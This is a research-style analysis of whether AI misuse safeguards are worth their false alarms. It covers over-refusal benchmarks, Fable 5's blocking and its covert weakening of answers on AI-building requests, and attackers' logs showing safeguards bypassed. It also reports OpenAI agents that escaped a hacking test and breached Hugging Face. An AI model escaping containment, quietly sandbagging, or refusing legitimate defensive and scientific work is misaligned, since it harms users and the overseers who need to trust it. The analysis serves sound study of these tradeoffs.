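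Anthropic uses such a two-stage system in a later model, Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe checks the model's internal activity on every request and sends anything suspicious to a second model, which reviews the exchange. Compared with Fable 5, Opus 5 hands fewer cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

As with missed attacks, a second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If both checks in the example react to innocent features such as the word "exploit", the second might repeat 30 percent of the first's false alarms, which would leave about 3,000 innocent sessions flagged instead of 100.

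False alarms also add up when each of several safeguards can block a request on its own, with no second check to clear it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) stacked seven safeguards around small, older models. The stack refused 83 percent of the legitimate prompts in a test of false refusals, compared with the 60 percent they would have expected from the safeguards' separate results. They had tuned most of the safeguards to block only 1 percent of a set of ordinary instructions, but found that this rate did not carry over to other harmless text.

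### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers call the refusal of legitimate requests over-refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured it in protein design, a field that uses AI models to plan new medicines and enzymes. The study used 47 sets of three prompts. Each set asks for the same kind of work on three different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated germs. The study ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models in May 2026.

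| Model | Refused, ordinary protein | Refused, most regulated target | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |

The last column measures how well a model distinguishes the two groups. A high refusal rate isn't enough to score well, since a model that refuses almost everything, as Kimi K2.6 did, barely distinguishes them. Opus 4.7 refused ordinary work more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, but Weidener and colleagues found no gain in detection.

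Their test could hardly have found one, because Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt about the most regulated targets. They also used no jailbreaks with these prompts, so the results can't show whether the stricter version is harder to bypass, which is one purpose of a safety margin. The prompts about regulated targets also describe legitimate research, so a model scores better for refusing scientists who may be working on a treatment. On a separate set of 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, Grok 4.20 and both versions of Opus refused every time.

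Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.3 percent of the ordinary protein prompts in this test. In *SciHazard* (2026), a test of safety across scientific subjects, the same model refused 74.8 percent of the benign questions and only 54.5 percent of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 refused 26 percent of the benign questions. Such tests often use questions that resemble dangerous ones, so these figures don't estimate f. They are more useful for comparing models on the same questions.

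Requests from real work are better evidence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 prompts, all from defenders, in an American competition where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the prompts overall, but 43.8 percent of requests for help securing a system's settings and 34.3 percent of requests for help analysing malware. They refused 30.5 percent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest.

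Students who said they had permission got more refusals. The models refused 21.8 percent of the prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the others. Students may have mentioned their role mostly when asking for something sensitive, which would produce the same pattern. To check, the researchers removed the mentions from refused prompts and tried again, and the refusal rate for these tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Some of this drop could be chance, because a model's answers vary and a few refused prompts would probably have succeeded on a second try unchanged. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat claims of permission as a warning sign because attackers often make false ones.

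The study probably overstates the refusal rate. A program counted any answer containing a phrase from a list as a refusal, and one of those phrases, "could be used for", can also appear in a helpful answer. In a sample of 200 answers, the program counted 50 percent as refusals and human readers counted 35 percent. The models also date from 2024, so the figures may not describe current systems. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusals with its competition score, which would have helped to estimate v, but they report no result in their paper.

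### What Anthropic has published about Fable 5

Fable 5 is a rare case in which a developer's figures can be compared with an outside test. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. In most of these cases, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would see a notice. This kind of fallback lowers v, because the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers.

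The 5 percent figure comes from Anthropic's early data and includes correct blocks as well as false alarms. It is also an average across all users, so some groups could be blocked far more often. If 4 percent of sessions concerned biology, for example, the classifiers could have redirected all of them and stayed below 5 percent. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked.

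*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of the model on eight sets of biomedical questions. Fable 5 refused between 8.0 and 99.4 percent of the questions in six sets and none in the other two. It refused 17.4 percent of questions styled on the US medical licensing exam and 1,115 of 1,122 questions asking for a rare-disease diagnosis. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 percent of the text questions. When the researchers reworded the rare-disease questions more neutrally, Fable 5 still refused 90.7 percent of those it had refused before.

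Fable 5 failed to answer 258 of the licensing-exam questions correctly, mostly because it refused. The other three models all answered 215 of those correctly. So, at least on these questions, a misuser could have got most of the withheld answers elsewhere. A doctor with access to another model would also lose little.

Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of the promised fallback. All 1,945 refusals came back under Fable 5's name, and most of those they examined contained no text. Anthropic had run some of its tests in a mode that blocks requests without a fallback, and the researchers' connection may have worked the same way. When a request is blocked like this, a program that calls the model automatically gets no answer, which can be far worse than getting a slightly weaker one.

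Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a new classifier that, in the company's tests, reduced biology fallbacks, in which a request goes to a weaker model, by about 85 percent. Anthropic had rewritten the rules about what to allow and retrained the classifier, which it said still generally caught harmful requests. The post doesn't give detection rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk. It also says that Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

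Anthropic defends launching Fable 5 with broad blocking rules by saying that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. If so, a blocked biologist lost little, since she would not have had Fable 5 during the delay either, and everyone else got access sooner. The defence is weaker if the company could have written narrower rules before the launch, and it stops applying once better classifiers are available. In cybersecurity, however, false alarms rose for a time because the classifier that Anthropic added when it restored Fable 5 in July flagged more harmless coding requests.

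*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a safeguard designed so that users would not notice it. According to the model's 319-page safety document, Fable 5 would give weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI systems. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and within a day it apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

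The number of users affected didn't reliably indicate the harm. Someone who gets an open refusal can try another tool, but someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may base weeks of work on it. Hidden false alarms are also hard to measure because users don't notice them and so can't report them. Even visible fallbacks complicated independent testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes several organisations that couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

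### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, a break-in by autonomous AI agents gave critics an example of a safeguard that obstructed a defender. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the agents entered part of its systems, moved between several internal computer clusters over a weekend, and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several passwords or access keys. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

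Hugging Face's AI tools had helped detect the break-in. To find out what the intruders had done, its team wanted AI models to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the log to leading commercial models. It contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. They used the model to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the exposed credentials inside the company.

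Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an incident, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The statement carries some weight because the company's business depends largely on open models, which gave it a commercial reason to say the opposite. Others went further. Nvidia cited the case when it launched an alliance to promote open models for security, and Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* concluded that effective defence would have been impossible without switching away from the commercial models.

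Hugging Face's disclosure documents a false alarm but gives no evidence that the false alarm increased the damage. The blocks affected the analysis of the attack, which the team completed quickly with another model. The disclosure doesn't name the commercial models, count the blocked requests, or state how much time the team lost before it switched. A smaller company without the computers or staff to run a large model might have lost much more.

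In its disclosure, Hugging Face also contrasts defenders, whom safeguards hold back, with attackers, who can ignore them. The company assumed at the time that the intruders were using either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were instead its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills. Kumari reports in *Decoded* that OpenAI had disabled some of the models' safeguards for the test.

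This case isn't evidence that attackers get past safeguards, since nobody had to defeat the ones OpenAI had switched off. It also doesn't show that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. The failure was in OpenAI's containment of the test. The contrast between attackers and defenders may still hold for criminals who use open-weight models, but showing that requires other evidence.

Some defenders of safeguards could reply that Hugging Face should have arranged special access in advance. OpenAI had a Trusted Access programme for security work, and Help Net Security reports that Hugging Face joined it afterwards, as part of settling its dispute with OpenAI. This suggests that at least one provider could have loosened its safeguards for the team. But a company can't wait for an application during a break-in, and many companies won't know they need access until one happens. Special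 access also wouldn't have kept the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own computers.

Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so blocking them would be a false positive, which the company would probably attribute to its safety margin. Hugging Face didn't say whether it tried a Claude model, but the case shows how such an error can arise. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an attacker's commands in a log can trigger them even when the user typed only a harmless question.

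A single well-documented case can show that something happens and how, but not how often. This one shows that safeguards sometimes obstruct people who are responding to an attack. If 2,000 companies a year used commercial models to investigate a break-in, the case would be compatible with safeguards blocking ten of them or 1,500. Companies that get the help they want also have little reason to publish a report about it.

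The frequency of very costly false alarms matters because a few can outweigh thousands of trivial ones. In the earlier example, the safeguard averted $30 million of harm and wrongly blocked 10,000 legitimate requests at $50 each. If 100 of those blocks delayed an incident team, and each delay let an intruder do another $100,000 of damage, they would cost $10 million, about 20 times as much as all the other blocks together, though the safeguard would still prevent more harm than it caused.

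Researchers could replace these invented numbers with real ones by giving recorded attack logs to several teams, some using models with the usual safeguards and some using models without them. They could then measure how many requests the models block and how much longer the investigation takes with safeguards. The teams without safeguards would be the control group that the Hugging Face case lacks.

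### Access for vetted users

Developers try to reduce the conflict between attackers and defenders by checking who is asking. A person or organisation applies, the developer verifies them, and their account gets a version of the model with some safeguards removed. Verification supplies information that a classifier lacks, because anyone can type "I'm on the blue team" but a verified employer is harder to fake.

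Vetting users changes how many malicious and honest requests a block stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of the public's requests for a working exploit are malicious. Blocking 1,000 of them stops 100 malicious requests and 900 honest ones. If only one in 1,000 requests from vetted users is malicious, blocking 1,000 of those stops one malicious request and 999 honest ones. A developer can reasonably block these requests from the public and allow them from vetted users, provided that the vetted users' accounts are hard to steal.

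Anthropic's main programme of this kind, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 for a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. Its members can use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic adds partners in consultation with the US government. It also planned a biology programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

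Vetted users are still monitored. Anthropic stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that are spread over many requests. This makes it safer to loosen the other safeguards, but it could exclude a hospital or law firm that is not allowed to let sensitive data leave its own systems.

Small programmes leave out most of the people who do defensive work. A technician at a small hospital probably doesn't run software that Anthropic considers critical, and students in a security competition may have no employer to vouch for them. Access can also depend on nationality. US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. The government approved its return for a set of US organisations on 26 June, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for other American and foreign partners that had already passed its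 checks.

Little is known about how long applicants wait. Anthropic's posts don't include approval times or the number of people turned down. In its launch post of 9 June, the company promised that some biomedical researchers would get access "in the coming weeks". On 7 August it was still describing trusted access as the way to close the gap for professional biologists. To judge whether a programme makes up for false alarms, outsiders would need to know how many legitimate users apply, how many get in, and how long they wait, since approval that takes two weeks would come too late to help a defender with an attack that lasts a weekend.

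## Records of real misuse and moves to unprotected models

People who misuse AI systems choose their own targets, decide how long to persist, and can switch tools when a model refuses, while red-teamers and trial participants do what researchers ask. Records of real misuse can therefore help to estimate d, the share of stopped attempts that succeed elsewhere, which tests of a single model can't measure. These records come mainly from files that attackers leave exposed and from reports by the companies whose models they use. Neither source covers a representative group of attackers.

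### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

AI coding tools save a history of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, analyzed such files in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). The attackers had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The files came from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The researchers found people using AI to write malicious software, expand criminal campaigns and look for security holes. They describe the collection as "a significant corpus" but don't say how many attackers or logs it contains.

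The researchers' main finding is that safeguards "did not provide much protection". Across models and platforms, most of the attackers got the models to comply, and none needed a technically sophisticated method.

The individual cases are more mixed. One attacker, who understood little about programming, wanted software to flood websites with traffic and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. The model wrote a basic version that already worked by the time the real purpose became clear. It then objected repeatedly, and the attacker had to argue with it over every repair. In other cases, models refused to run an attack against a live website and would not test a company's systems without proof of permission. The same user sometimes got a refusal in one conversation and help with a similar request in another.

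Attackers who got help from AI models didn't always succeed. One had a model try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Another collected data from 54 of the 9,180 systems on their target list. Cisco Talos found that results depended largely on the attacker's skill. Novices produced working tools but couldn't improve them, while experts built highly effective ones.

Some of the people in the logs may not have been attackers. In one case, the files listed the systems a company had authorised outsiders to test and the rewards it would pay for each kind of flaw. The researchers judged this user legitimate, so the model was right to help. In other cases, they couldn't tell whether the user had permission. Counting every helpful answer as a failure would overstate how often the safeguards failed.

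The logs are good evidence that safeguards on widely used coding tools often fail to stop computer crime. They are much weaker evidence about other safeguards, such as classifiers for biological weapons. The analysis names the coding tools but not the model versions, so it doesn't show how the strictest cybersecurity classifiers of mid-2026 performed.

### What developers report about banned accounts

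AI companies can see refused requests as well as successful ones, and they sometimes see an operation while its members are still preparing it. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. It found that the networks mostly added AI to old methods to work faster and did not gain new offensive abilities.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building surveillance tools, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the malicious purpose was harder to see. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group test-fired a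 rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that could run without Claude.

A refusal can also change what an attacker does without stopping the operation. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator wrote claims from anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but the refusal may have protected the people the operator wanted to name. An analyst who recorded only whether the operation continued would miss this possible benefit.

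Bans have a limited effect when attackers can get new accounts. One French-speaking activist used stolen access keys for a month to attack European political organisations and the companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. OpenAI has also described a Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter cybersecurity safeguards than the models that attackers did misuse. Effective safeguards could explain this, but so could limited availability. Fable 5 was available for less than three months of the period the report covers, with an interruption, and few people had access to Mythos models. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse of these models.

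### The people who are missing

Suppose 1,000 people try to use a protected model for crime, and one in ten of those who get help later exposes their logs. If the safeguard makes 900 people give up, 100 get help and researchers find ten sets of logs. If the safeguard stops nobody, all 1,000 get help and researchers find 100 sets. The success rate in the logs is 100 percent in both cases, because the logs come only from people who got help.

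The Talos collection is less extreme than this, since it includes some refusals. But people who received a refusal and gave up had no criminal operation to expose, so they are probably much rarer in the logs than among everyone who tried. Counting the logs doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how many people tried or how many left their files exposed.

The effort attackers needed is more informative. If the safeguards were hard to get past, the people who succeeded would mostly be skilled or very persistent. The logs include many people who were neither, which suggests that getting past the safeguards took little effort for these requests. However, careful attackers are less likely to leave files exposed, and they may do more damage than the people in the sample.

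Developers' reports include only the misuse that the company caught. A company that bans 1,000 accounts may have caught nearly all its malicious users or very few. Anthropic also says it chose the cases it reports because they were notable and novel, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like.

Better detection can make attackers seem more dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify and scored each for how much AI assistance contributed to risk. The share scored at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

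The same rise could occur even if the attackers didn't change. Suppose there are 200 higher-risk accounts and 800 low-risk ones in each half of the year, and the company catches 100 of the low-risk ones each time. If it catches 50 of the higher-risk accounts in the first half, they make up 33 percent of those caught. If better monitoring catches 128 in the second half, they make up 56 percent. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise, though they also point to more attackers asking for help inside networks they had already entered.

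These records are more reliable for describing what attackers ask for. Of the 832 accounts, 574 used AI to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Red-teamers could use these patterns to write more realistic test requests, although attackers who avoided detection may have asked for different things.

Outside tips can help estimate how many operations a company misses. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic's investigation in the Central African Republic also started with a tip from outside researchers. If a company finds 40 operations on its own, outsiders find 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the company has found half of the outsiders' cases. If it finds the same share of all operations, there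 are about 80, of which 30 are on neither list. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous operations, and the method works only if the company makes its list before it receives the tips.

### "They will just use an open model"

A common argument against safeguards is that anyone a commercial model refuses can switch to an open-weight model without safeguards. This makes a safeguard useless only if such a model is available and good enough for the task, and if the people who are refused actually switch to it.

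Unprotected models are easy to find. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In October the company took down one that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. The count doesn't show how capable the models are or how many people use them for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, points out that a model without them need not serve a harmful purpose. Defenders may want one too, as Hugging Face's own team did when commercial models refused to analyse a break-in at the company.

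Some open-weight models are now capable enough to help attackers. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, so independent tests would be more convincing.

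The Talos logs also contain direct evidence that some people switch to unprotected models. One Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a protected model to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram. After it refused, the attacker moved to an unprotected model, which did the work quickly. The refusal delayed the attacker, but in at least one case the attacker's AI agent still copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

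OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the group's own computers. A refusal was unlikely to stop an organisation of that size, though ChatGPT's help might have improved the campaign or let it start sooner.

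Other attackers worked hard to use commercial models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that hid their location to reach ChatGPT when they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI says it can't determine why. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The criminal probably wouldn't have gone to so much trouble if free models had served just as well.

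Theft of access keys is weaker evidence that attackers prefer commercial models. Anthropic notes that attackers can resell a stolen key, run the model at someone else's expense, and hide behind the key's legitimate owner. They might want keys for these reasons even if an open-weight model were equally capable.

We can't tell from the Talos logs how many attackers switch to unprotected models, either. Cisco Talos writes in *The story behind the intelligence* that attackers are "freely leveraging unconstrained models" while safeguards slow defenders down. Yet Axios reports that the people in the logs used mostly closed models. Both descriptions could be misleading about attackers in general, because the tools that produced the logs mainly connect to commercial models. Someone who used only an open-weight model could easily be missing from the logs.

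### What a delay is worth

Open-weight models tend to match the best closed models' abilities some months later. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the overall lag at about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag for cyber tasks at four to seven months. The lag for a particular ability may be longer or shorter.

These estimates imply that, for an ability only the newest closed models have, d starts well below 1 and rises as open-weight models catch up. A safeguard on a new ability can therefore delay misuse by several months even if every attacker eventually switches to an unprotected model.

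The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 security holes in common software, and each hole that attackers know about costs victims $10,000 a month until somebody repairs it. Defenders use the same model and repair 20 percent of the remaining holes each month. If attackers have the model from the start, losses total $50 million. If a safeguard delays attackers by four months, about 410 holes remain at the end of the delay, and losses total about $20 million.

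In this example, the share of harm that a delay prevents is

1 − (1 − r)^m

where r is the share of remaining holes that defenders repair each month and m is the length of the delay in months.

| Holes repaired each month | Harm prevented by a four-month delay | Harm prevented by a seven-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 30% |
| 20% | 59% | 79% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |

If defenders fix nothing during the delay, or the danger is one that nobody can fix, the safeguard only postpones the harm, though people may still value several more months without an attack. The example also assumes that the safeguard stops every attacker during the delay, and the Talos logs are good reason to doubt that.

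A safeguard that also blocks defenders can waste the time it gains. If defenders can repair nothing during the four-month delay and then repair the usual 20 percent a month, the losses are $50 million, the same as with no safeguard. If they can repair 10 percent a month during the delay and 20 percent afterwards, the losses are about $33 million, so the safeguard still helps. But if the safeguard holds them to 10 percent permanently, the losses reach about $66 million and the safeguard has backfired. This could happen if attackers switched to an open-weight model and defenders didn't. Giving vetted defenders early access avoids the problem if it reaches the people who make the repairs.

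### Measuring the effect in use

Better estimates require comparing attackers who face a safeguard with similar attackers who don't. A developer can do this by giving a new safeguard to some randomly chosen accounts first and to the others later. Investigators who don't know which accounts have it then count the harmful operations in each group. They need to detect misuse without relying on the new safeguard, or they will catch a larger share of it in the accounts that have the safeguard.

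The main difficulty in comparing protected and unprotected accounts is that attackers can move from one group to the other. Suppose each group would have had 25 harmful operations without the safeguard, but with it investigators find ten in the protected group and 40 in the unprotected group. Comparing the groups suggests that the safeguard cut misuse by 75 percent, but the total is still 50 because 15 operations moved to unprotected accounts. Investigators therefore also need to check whether misuse in the unprotected group has risen. Introducing the safeguard country by country could make moving harder, though not for people who can hide their location.

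Another approach compares requests that score just above and just below a classifier's blocking threshold. If the classifier blocks every request that scores above 50, requests that score 49 and 51 are nearly alike, but the model answers only the one that scores 49. The developer can follow the accounts that sent requests on each side of the threshold and count how many end up with, for instance, working malware. It could also give accounts slightly different thresholds at random. Either method measures the effect of blocking borderline requests, which may differ from the effect of blocking obviously malicious ones. The developer also can't distinguish someone who gave up from someone who switched to another company's model, unless the companies share data.

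Tracing harmful material to the model that made it would help fill this gap. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss such tracing for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The American organisation that collects reports of this abuse received more than 440,000 reports involving AI-generated material in the first half of 2025. Such counts don't depend on an AI company noticing misuse, but they don't show which models made the material. Watermarks and records of an image's origin can, and Kale and colleagues recommend that developers apply them reliably.

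Suppose investigators use watermarks to trace 200 of 1,000 harmful images to one company's model, but can't trace the other 800. The company then tightens its safeguards, and over the next period investigators trace only 50 images to its model. If the number of untraceable images stays at 800, the safeguards have probably prevented 150 images. If it rises to 950, users have probably moved to other tools or learned to remove the watermark. Images from open-weight models are the hardest to trace, because users can modify the models to remove the watermark.

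For its June 2026 report, OpenAI matched posts on X to text that banned accounts had generated with ChatGPT. It also found that a related group of accounts had apparently not posted any text from its models. But the investigators started with suspicious accounts, not a representative sample of propaganda, so the results don't show how much propaganda comes from ChatGPT or how a safeguard affects the total amount.

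None of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Cisco Talos reports described here includes a staggered introduction or a threshold comparison. Developers have had opportunities to run such studies and may have done so without publishing them. When Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, for example, it published the fall in redirected requests but not the effect on misuse. The evidence on academic publishing has a similar gap. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on the use of AI in writing and reviewing research. It found good evidence that journals and conferences had adopted controls, but much less on how people adapted to them.

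These designs suit common kinds of misuse, such as scams and malware. They can't directly measure whether a safeguard prevents biological attacks, because a study would almost certainly record no attacks with or without the safeguard. Researchers could still measure earlier steps, such as how often blocked users keep asking for dangerous instructions, but they would then have to estimate how many of those users could have carried out an attack.

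## How similar claims fared in other fields

The published evidence on AI can't yet show how many people a safeguard turns away for good, or how many users it makes careless. Researchers have studied both effects for decades in other fields. Critics of seat-belt laws predicted that protected drivers would take more risks, and critics of crime prevention predicted that blocked offenders would go elsewhere. The results roughly indicate plausible values for R, the harm from changed behaviour, and d, the share of stopped attempts that succeed elsewhere. They aren't a reliable guide to how often such critics are right, because researchers tend to study disputed measures.

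### Seat belts and careless driving

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules had changed how people drive, and he found evidence of some increase in risk-taking after the rules came in. He reasoned that drivers have a "demand for risk", so they drive less carefully if a crash becomes less dangerous to them. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that additional deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. This is an ineffectiveness claim, but it would be a backfire claim if he had concluded that the additional deaths outnumbered the lives saved.

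Later studies differed on the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the safety devices' protection appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no riskier driving. But Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests found an offsetting effect, usually in national or state totals.

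Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, show how such totals can mislead. Using figures on seat-belt use and road deaths in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, they analysed deaths among people in cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A seat belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, pedestrian deaths should rise.

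The estimated effect of seat belt use on deaths depended heavily on the method. The table converts each estimate into the change in deaths per billion miles driven when belt use rises by 10 percentage points.

| Method | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all states and years | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Allow for lasting differences between states | −0.27 | −0.01 |
| Also use only the changes in belt use that laws brought about | −0.52 | +0.07 |

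In the first row, deaths rise with seat belt use, which could be misread as evidence that belts kill people. Cohen and Einav explain that people are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous, so this pattern can appear even if belts save lives. The third row avoids most of this problem because states passed seat belt laws at different times, mainly for political reasons unrelated to death rates. A similar error could easily occur with AI. Developers put their strictest safeguards on their most capable models, so a simple comparison might find more serious misuse attempts where safeguards are strictest.

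The increase of 0.07 among people outside cars is not statistically significant, but the true effect could still be larger than zero. The top of the 95 percent interval is about 0.21, which would cancel 40 percent of the 0.52 saved inside cars. The study therefore can't rule out a fair amount of risk compensation, though it does rule out enough to make seat belts useless.

Supporters had also exaggerated the laws' benefits. The US government estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. They attribute the gap to how officials had estimated belt use, rather than to careless driving.

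Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt cut deaths in cars by 5 to 9 percent. Most of their analyses found no effect on people outside cars. But when they gave more weight to populous states, three of four analyses linked stricter enforcement to more deaths outside cars, as Peltzman would have predicted. Cohen and Einav had found a similar result in one analysis and couldn't explain it.

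Racing drivers seem to behave differently from commuters. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. From 1963 to 1973, safety changes left the number of driver casualties about the same on average. Racing drivers have more reason than commuters to use extra safety to drive faster, because speed improves their chance of winning, rather than just saving a few minutes on the way to work.

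### Crime that moves elsewhere

If a city puts better locks on the cars in one district, it might displace crime, leading to more car thefts in the next district or more burglaries. But crime can also fall in places that the measure doesn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations, since evaluators of one project might look for displacement both to nearby streets and to other kinds of crime. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent.

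These averages hide a difference that matters for AI. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a US organisation that collects evaluations of crime prevention, reports the results by type.

| Where researchers looked | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other places | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Other kinds of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Other targets | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Other methods | 49 | 22% | 12% |
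| Other times | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for nearby places. In the other four rows combined, researchers found displacement in 28 percent of observations and diffusion in 17 percent. Someone who switches from a protected AI model to an unprotected one is changing methods, so the favourable figures for nearby places are a poor guide to that kind of switch.

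The percentages also show how often researchers saw any displacement, not how much crime moved. Suppose 100 projects each prevent 50 burglaries, and displacement occurs in 26 of them. If 20 burglaries move each time, the total is 520 out of 5,000, so d is about 0.10. If all 50 move each time, d is 0.26. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amounts for 13 of the projects they reviewed. When crime moved to other places, it tended to increase there by less than the project had reduced it.

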